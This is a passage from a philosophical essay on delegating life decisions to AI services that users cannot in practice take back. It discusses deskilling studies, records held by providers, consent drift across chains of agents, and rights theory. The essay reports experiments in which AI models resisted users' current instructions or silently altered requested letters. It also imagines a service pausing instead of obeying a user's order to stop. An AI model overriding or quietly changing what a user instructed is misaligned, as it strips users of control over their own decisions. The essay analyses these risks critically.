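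When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If enthusiasm for a surrender fades as quickly, a long wait between the conversation and the signature would protect Ruth from much of the persuasion. But the participants had talked to the system only for the experiment, while Ruth talks to hers every day, and it could renew its arguments whenever her interest flagged. The system would therefore have to avoid raising the subject during the wait. Independent advice would also help, though a human adviser might find it hard to be as persuasive as the system. The debaters could not match the AI systems even after about sixteen hours of paid preparation and coaching.

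## Delegation to AI that cannot in practice be taken back

Suppose Ruth avoids every kind of surrender and signs up for an AI service she can cancel at any time. Fifteen years later the cancel button still works, but the service has chosen all her jobs and homes since she was forty. She doesn't know where her savings are or why she lives in Aberdeen, and the thought of working it out frightens her. Her delegation has become practically irrevocable, meaning she is still entitled to end it but no longer able to. Views that all permit revocable delegation differ on whether she has now given up her right.

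Ruth can press the button, but she may be unable to tell whether she has reason to press it, or to manage her life afterwards. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to the paper, a person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for putting things right in order to oversee an agent effectively. Ruth's contract guarantees only the authority to act, and she can keep that while losing the rest.

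Leaving can also be difficult without being impossible. If Ruth would need a month of tedious paperwork to run her own affairs again, she can still leave but may prefer not to. She is much less able to leave if, after that month, she still could not tell a good job offer from a bad one. This could happen in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Skills that fade

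Some direct evidence about fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors performed without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations in the three months afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and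 their average experience was nearly 28 years.

However, a comparison of two periods cannot show that the AI caused the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have missed more because they were busier. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists seasonal variation and changes in the patient mix as other possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

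A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI. Their rate in the last phase was 36.3 per cent, but once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, it was about the same as at the start. Neither group, then, learned anything lasting from the AI. The trial used a different measure from the Polish study, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations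 in the last phase. Together, the two studies do not settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skills.

Even a clear result would apply only loosely to Ruth's choices. A doctor looks for polyps several times a day and others can check what she finds, whereas Ruth may choose a home six times in her life and nobody can mark her choice right or wrong. She therefore has less skill to lose than the doctors, but she would also have fewer chances to recover it. Choosing a home also requires her to know what she cares about, and studies of doctors spotting polyps can't show whether people forget that.

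Some losses of skill do no harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They think losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values, or to act on them. By this test, Ruth can safely forget how to compare energy tariffs, but it would matter much more if she forgot how to tell whether a job was making her unhappy.

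### Records held by the service

After fifteen years, the service has a record of why Ruth turned down a job in Leeds, which landlords treated her badly and what she has promised her sister. If she leaves without this record, she has to start again with less information about her own life than the company has.

The record also strengthens the provider's bargaining position. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to study users who let AI agents operate their accounts on digital platforms. Users put work into specifying their preferences and setting up routines, and much of that work is useful only within the relationship. Whoever controls access can then demand better terms, because the user would lose that work if the relationship ended. Economists call this hold-up. Zhang and Xu consider a platform that might shut an agent out, but Ruth's provider could exploit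 her in the same way. If rebuilding her records elsewhere would cost her £3,000 in time and mistakes, the provider could make its service almost £3,000 worse and she would still be better off staying. That figure is invented, and the paper's simulations also use assumed values, so neither shows how often people stay with a service for this reason.

### Authority passed to other agents

Ruth's service might ask one agent to find a flat. That agent might ask a second to check her credit, and the second might send her bank statements to a third. As Jenkins and colleagues point out, if she withdraws her consent halfway through, the withdrawal may not reach all of them. An agent that has not received it may keep working, and a company that already has her data may keep it. Ruth would face the same problem if she dismissed Martin and did not tell his bank, but she would at least know which bank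 he used.

Consent can also change when robots pass tasks to one another, a problem Haklidir (2026) analyses in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*. A resident tells a household robot to keep the house tidy. That robot asks a kitchen robot to clean, and the kitchen robot arranges for a delivery robot to throw away expired items. Each step is a reasonable interpretation of the instruction before it, but the resident never agreed to let anyone dispose of her property.

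Haklidir measures this drift as the share of the actions the last agent treats as permitted that fall outside the original permission. If the last agent in Ruth's chain treats ten actions as permitted and she agreed to only seven of them, the drift is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. She could cancel the permission she remembers giving and still not know about the other three. Haklidir's examples are imaginary, and the workshop experts gave their judgement about what could go wrong. Neither source measures how often a withdrawal of consent fails to get through.

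### Old patterns over new instructions

To take back control, Ruth may have to give the service an instruction that contradicts everything it has learned about her. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for when an assistant's picture of a user overrides her current instruction without her permission.

Yang first tested six AI models with a simulated executive who had dismissed an employee called Alex. Over ten rounds of conversation, the model and the executive developed a view on whether the dismissal was right. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that contradicted that view. The models complied in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 complied in all 45 of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no prior conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the conversation history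 made them resist. Of the 197 documents, 71 contained unrequested changes, such as added apologies.

Yang then studied how this affects people in an experiment with 360 American adults. Each managed an imaginary investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. After another investor in the story pulled out, all the participants decided to withdraw and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. Yang randomly assigned each participant to receive one of six scripted replies from the assistant.

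| The assistant's reply | Sent any letter | Sent a letter that cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether they wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier work | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision without citing details | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Questioned the decision by citing their own main reason for investing | 46.8% | 46.8% |
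| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 86.7% | 11.7% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent the letter that suspended the investment. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted the suspension, while 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Some of the 34 may have changed their minds for other reasons, since 43 per cent of the people whose assistant obeyed also came to prefer suspension. But people who received the altered letter were no more likely than those whose assistant obeyed to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

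The experiment shows that people can lose control of a decision without noticing any resistance. But it used one business letter in a made-up story, with no real money at stake, and participants could not edit the letter themselves. The conversations with real models lasted much less than fifteen years, and Yang did not test systems that remember users from one session to the next. Someone leaving a partner or a job might read the letter more carefully, and might also welcome some resistance. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, so he told an assistant not to write complete code for him and was pleased when it later refused to. Unlike him, the participants had not asked the assistant to hold them to anything.

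The danger to Ruth is greatest if she has to revoke the delegation through the service itself. If she says "stop choosing for me" and the service decides she is having one of her bad weeks, it could pause for a few days and then resume.

### Coming to want what the system chooses

Suppose instead that Ruth has all her skills and records, and the service would obey her at once if she overruled it, but she never wants to because her tastes have grown to fit its choices. It would be odd to call her unable to leave, since she could leave if she wanted to. If something has gone wrong, it is in how she came to have those tastes.

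Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They asked whether a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, lead her to value judgements that are not really hers, or lead her to act against her values. Claude models rated the conversations so that no researcher read them. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

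The raters found severe potential for each kind of distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 per cent for those about software development. Some people asked the AI for the exact wording of romantic messages and for instructions on when to send them. A few addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of these conversations were role-play. One group of heavily dependent users asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first".

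These findings are closer to Ruth's life than the studies of doctors and investors, but they mostly concern what could happen. The raters found signs that people had actually acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Typically someone had sent an AI-written message and then regretted it, in one case saying "it wasn't me". The true figure may be higher, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the AI.

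The raters found no case in which someone had clearly adopted value judgements that were not their own. Single conversations could hardly reveal such a change, since it might take years and the person might never notice it. Researchers would have to record what people want before they start delegating, then follow them for a long time. They would also have to follow similar people who don't delegate, because everyone's wishes change with age. So there is some evidence that people hand over personal decisions and regret it, but little evidence that they come to want whatever the system chooses.

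Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's immediate preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but allow that many may simply like to defer. Ruth has always said she does. A provider that trained its system on her approval could therefore make her more dependent without intending to.

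### Choices that cannot be undone

Revoking a delegation changes only what happens next. If the service sold Ruth's house ten years ago and prices have since doubled, or steered her away from a man she might have married, closing her account won't bring those options back. People who choose for themselves also make irreversible choices, so this alone does not make her less free than they are. But someone who delegates may not realise that an irreversible choice is being made, and the more such choices the service makes, the less useful the power to revoke becomes.

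Haklidir proposes that a robot should ask for fresh consent when the risk in acting on old consent is too high. Each action gets four scores between 0 and 1, for how irreversible it is, how long ago the person consented, how many times the task has been handed over, and how vague the permission was. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and the other factors 0.2 each, and the robot has to ask if the weighted total is above 0.45. In one example, a patient agrees to "daily care", and three hours and three robots later a machine is about to give her medicine. Giving the medicine scores 0.6 for irreversibility, which adds 0.24 to the total. The delay adds 0.075, the handovers 0.12 and the vague permission 0.06. The total is 0.495, so the robot has to ask. Moving a pillow totals only 0.215, so the robot may go ahead.

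The weights and threshold are illustrative, and with these numbers a completely irreversible action could score as little as 0.4 if the permission was recent, clear and direct. Haklidir therefore adds a separate rule that a robot must always ask before doing anything that cannot be undone. A similar rule would suit Ruth, who might let the service renew her lease without asking but have it ask before selling her home or resigning from her job for her.

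### Whether practical irrevocability is alienation

On Hohfeld's analysis, Ruth's right is unchanged. She has the same power to dismiss the service as on the day she signed up, and nobody has gained authority over her. Hohfeld distinguished legal powers from physical and mental abilities, so losing an ability does not remove a power. A defender of full alienability such as Block would agree that Ruth has sold nothing and that no one may force her to return if she leaves. Practical irrevocability is not alienation, because alienation requires another person to gain a right or authority.

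Ruth can cancel the service only if she understands what cancelling means. If she became so dependent that she could not understand this, a strict will theorist might have to say that she had lost the right to decide for herself, since will theory has difficulty ascribing rights to people who can't exercise control over them. But she would then have lost the right much as people lose it through dementia, not by giving it to the provider.

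Interest theorists think Ruth should keep the power to revoke because it protects her if the provider becomes greedy or the service stops suiting her. A power she can't use gives her little of that protection, though it may still deter the provider a little. They can say that she keeps her right, and that her interest in being able to leave is important enough to impose further duties on the provider, such as giving her copies of her records and not making cancellation difficult.

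Mill's argument about slavery also applies in part. If Ruth stays because she couldn't cope alone, her staying is no more evidence that the service is good for her than a slave's staying is that slavery is good. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 people who hand over their choices, the total gain was 26,800 units if all 300 who did badly left after a year. The gain falls to 3,400 if half of those 300 can't manage to leave, and the group as a whole loses if more than about 57 per cent can't.

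But Mill argued that courts should not enforce a slave's contract, and Ruth can already cancel hers, so declaring it void would not help her. His argument does give others a reason not to take her staying as proof that she is content, and perhaps a reason to offer her help.

McConnell's example of parents who must monitor their child's school applies most clearly when other people are involved. Suppose the service, rather than Martin, manages the money that Ruth holds for her niece. If Ruth can no longer read the accounts or judge whether to replace the service, she is failing in her duty to her niece, whatever her contract allows. The example applies less clearly to Ruth's own savings, as was also true when Martin managed them.

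So the loss can be nearly as bad for Ruth as a surrender, but other people should respond to it differently. After a surrender, Martin claims that she owes him obedience, and a court can help by rejecting his claim. When a delegation becomes irrevocable in practice, there is no such claim to reject. Ruth still has the power to end the delegation, but she needs records, time and perhaps a patient friend, and with enough help she may become able to use it.

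### Whether someone who drifts has consented

Ruth consented to the service on the first day, and she may have consented to each extension as she let it handle her bills, then her savings, then her jobs. That does not mean she agreed to become unable to leave. Lovett made a similar point about people who lose most of their freedom through a series of reasonable commitments. Jenkins and colleagues warn that people may give up a great deal of autonomy before they notice how much.

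*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which a person's consent enables others to restrict her later choices in ways she could not foresee. The paper is mainly about people who let companies train AI on their data. Someone who shares her financial history, for example, may help build a system that later refuses her a loan. Ruth's case is simpler in one respect, because she deals with the service every day and has more chance to see what is happening.

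A person can consent to a risk without wanting the result. Someone who stops speaking French for thirty years can't complain that she has forgotten it. If the provider clearly warned Ruth that people who delegate for a long time may find it hard to stop, and she went ahead, she accepted some risk of this. But Feinberg required a choice to be more voluntary when it is harder to undo. A quick click may have been enough consent to a service Ruth could leave the next month, but not to one she could never leave, so the provider can't use that click to justify her present condition.

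When a person can no longer take back decisions she delegated to an AI, whether anyone has wronged her depends on how that happened. If her skills faded because she didn't use them, she may have nobody to blame. If the provider hid her records or trained the system to discourage her from leaving, it took advantage of consent she gave for something else.

### Keeping the power to leave usable

One remedy is to make authority expire unless the user renews it. In Haklidir's scheme, each consent has a start and an end, and an agent may not pass it on unless the person has expressly allowed this. If Ruth's service lost its authority over her career every year unless she renewed it, the arrangement would end even if she never noticed a problem. Agents that never heard of her withdrawal would also lose their permission when it expired.

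But a renewal can become a formality. Jenkins and colleagues note that people stopped reading cookie notices because websites showed them so many. A yearly review of one area of life would probably work better than a weekly request. The service would also need a safe way to stop. If its authority over her bills lapsed while she was in hospital, it should keep paying her rent and leave everything else alone.

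*Delegation Rights* proposes conditions under which platforms would have to admit a user's AI agent. Zhang and Xu define a delegation right as a revocable authority, limited in scope, for an agent to act in a user's name and do only what she may already do with her own account. The claim to protection fails if the authority cannot be revoked or if nobody can audit what the agent does. Under their preferred arrangement, a platform could not refuse an agent just because it was automated if the agent met set standards, including on revocation and security.

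If Ruth's bank and letting agency had to accept any agent that met the standards, she could dismiss one service and hire another without learning to do everything herself. However, the proposal treats revocation as ending the agent's access to an account. An agent could meet every condition and still leave its user unable to cope when that access ends.

Under article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people may withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. If someone consented with one click, the provider can't make them phone several departments to withdraw.

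The rule is a useful model but covers only part of the problem. It concerns data rather than decisions, and companies can often rely on legal grounds other than consent. Withdrawal does not undo what a company has already lawfully done. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that once a developer has trained a model on someone's data, removing its influence is very hard without retraining the model. Haklidir adds that the GDPR does not deal with consent that one autonomous system passes to another. Even when the rule works perfectly, it only makes withdrawing easy, and Ruth's difficulty starts the morning after she withdraws.

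Exportable records would help her with that. A short account of each major decision, including the options the service rejected and its reasons, would be more useful than a list of transactions. Ruth, or a friend, could then see how her life had been run, and a new service could take over without starting from nothing. If the export includes the old service's picture of her character, the new service might hold her to the same patterns, so she should be able to export the facts without that picture.

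Finally, Ruth could practise by choosing her own holidays, or by running her own budget for one month a year. This seems sensible, but it may not be enough. The doctors in the Polish study still worked without AI on some days, and their unaided performance fell anyway, so if the AI was responsible, occasional practice did not prevent the decline. The Norwegian doctors showed no loss. Researchers could test the idea by asking randomly chosen users of such a service to make one kind of decision unaided, then comparing how well they and the other users coped during a month without the service.

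### People who can no longer decide

One may object that all this effort protects a way out, but the people who most need it can't use it. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, one group of dependent users seemed unable to get through the day without instructions, and one of them wrote "I can not make a decision and just cry". Telling such a person that they may leave at any time could seem almost cruel.

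The objection is right about people in that condition, who need care more than a way to cancel. But leaving a service takes much less ability than running one's whole life. Ruth might be unable to choose a pension and still be able to see that she is miserable and ask her sister for help. She could also move to another service, or hand over one area at a time. The exit is useful to her as long as she can recognise that something is wrong and has somebody she trusts to help.

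The option to leave also helps people who never use it. If many customers can leave easily and a provider can't tell which ones, it has a reason to treat all of them well. An AI service might well be able to tell, since it knows a lot about its users. It could then offer good terms to customers who might leave and poor ones to those who depend on it. Ruth could not detect this, but an outside auditor would catch it by comparing the two groups.

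### Whether the exit should be unwaivable

Another objection, from the opposite side, is that Ruth may not want annual reviews or copies of her records, and might prefer a cheaper service without them. If the law doesn't let her waive these protections, it seems to overrule her for her own good.

Pino's distinction between possessing a right and exercising it answers much of this. If Ruth can't waive her power to leave, she has to accept having that power, but she never has to leave, read her records or take back a decision. The rule can also be justified without knowing what is good for her. As with the nurses' protective equipment, if people could waive the protections, providers would probably make the waiver a standard term, and those who wanted an exit would struggle to find one.

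Even with this reply, the rule is still somewhat paternalistic. It makes someone who really would have been happier with the cheaper service pay a little more, partly to protect her from a mistake. That seems minor compared with the harm the rule prevents, particularly since she can still delegate as much as she likes. The reply is also stronger for some of the remedies than for others. She doesn't have to do anything extra if the rule only gives her access to records and a way to cancel without going through the system. With an annual expiry, she has to renew the delegation once a year, which is a slight burden even for someone who hates deciding.

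Requiring Ruth to decide unaided for set periods is different, because it would turn her right to decide into a duty. A hospital may require its doctors to practise without AI, since patients would suffer if the system failed and the doctors could not cope. But Ruth's holidays and budget mostly concern her alone, so she should be free to refuse if a provider offers her a month of practice and explains why she might want it.
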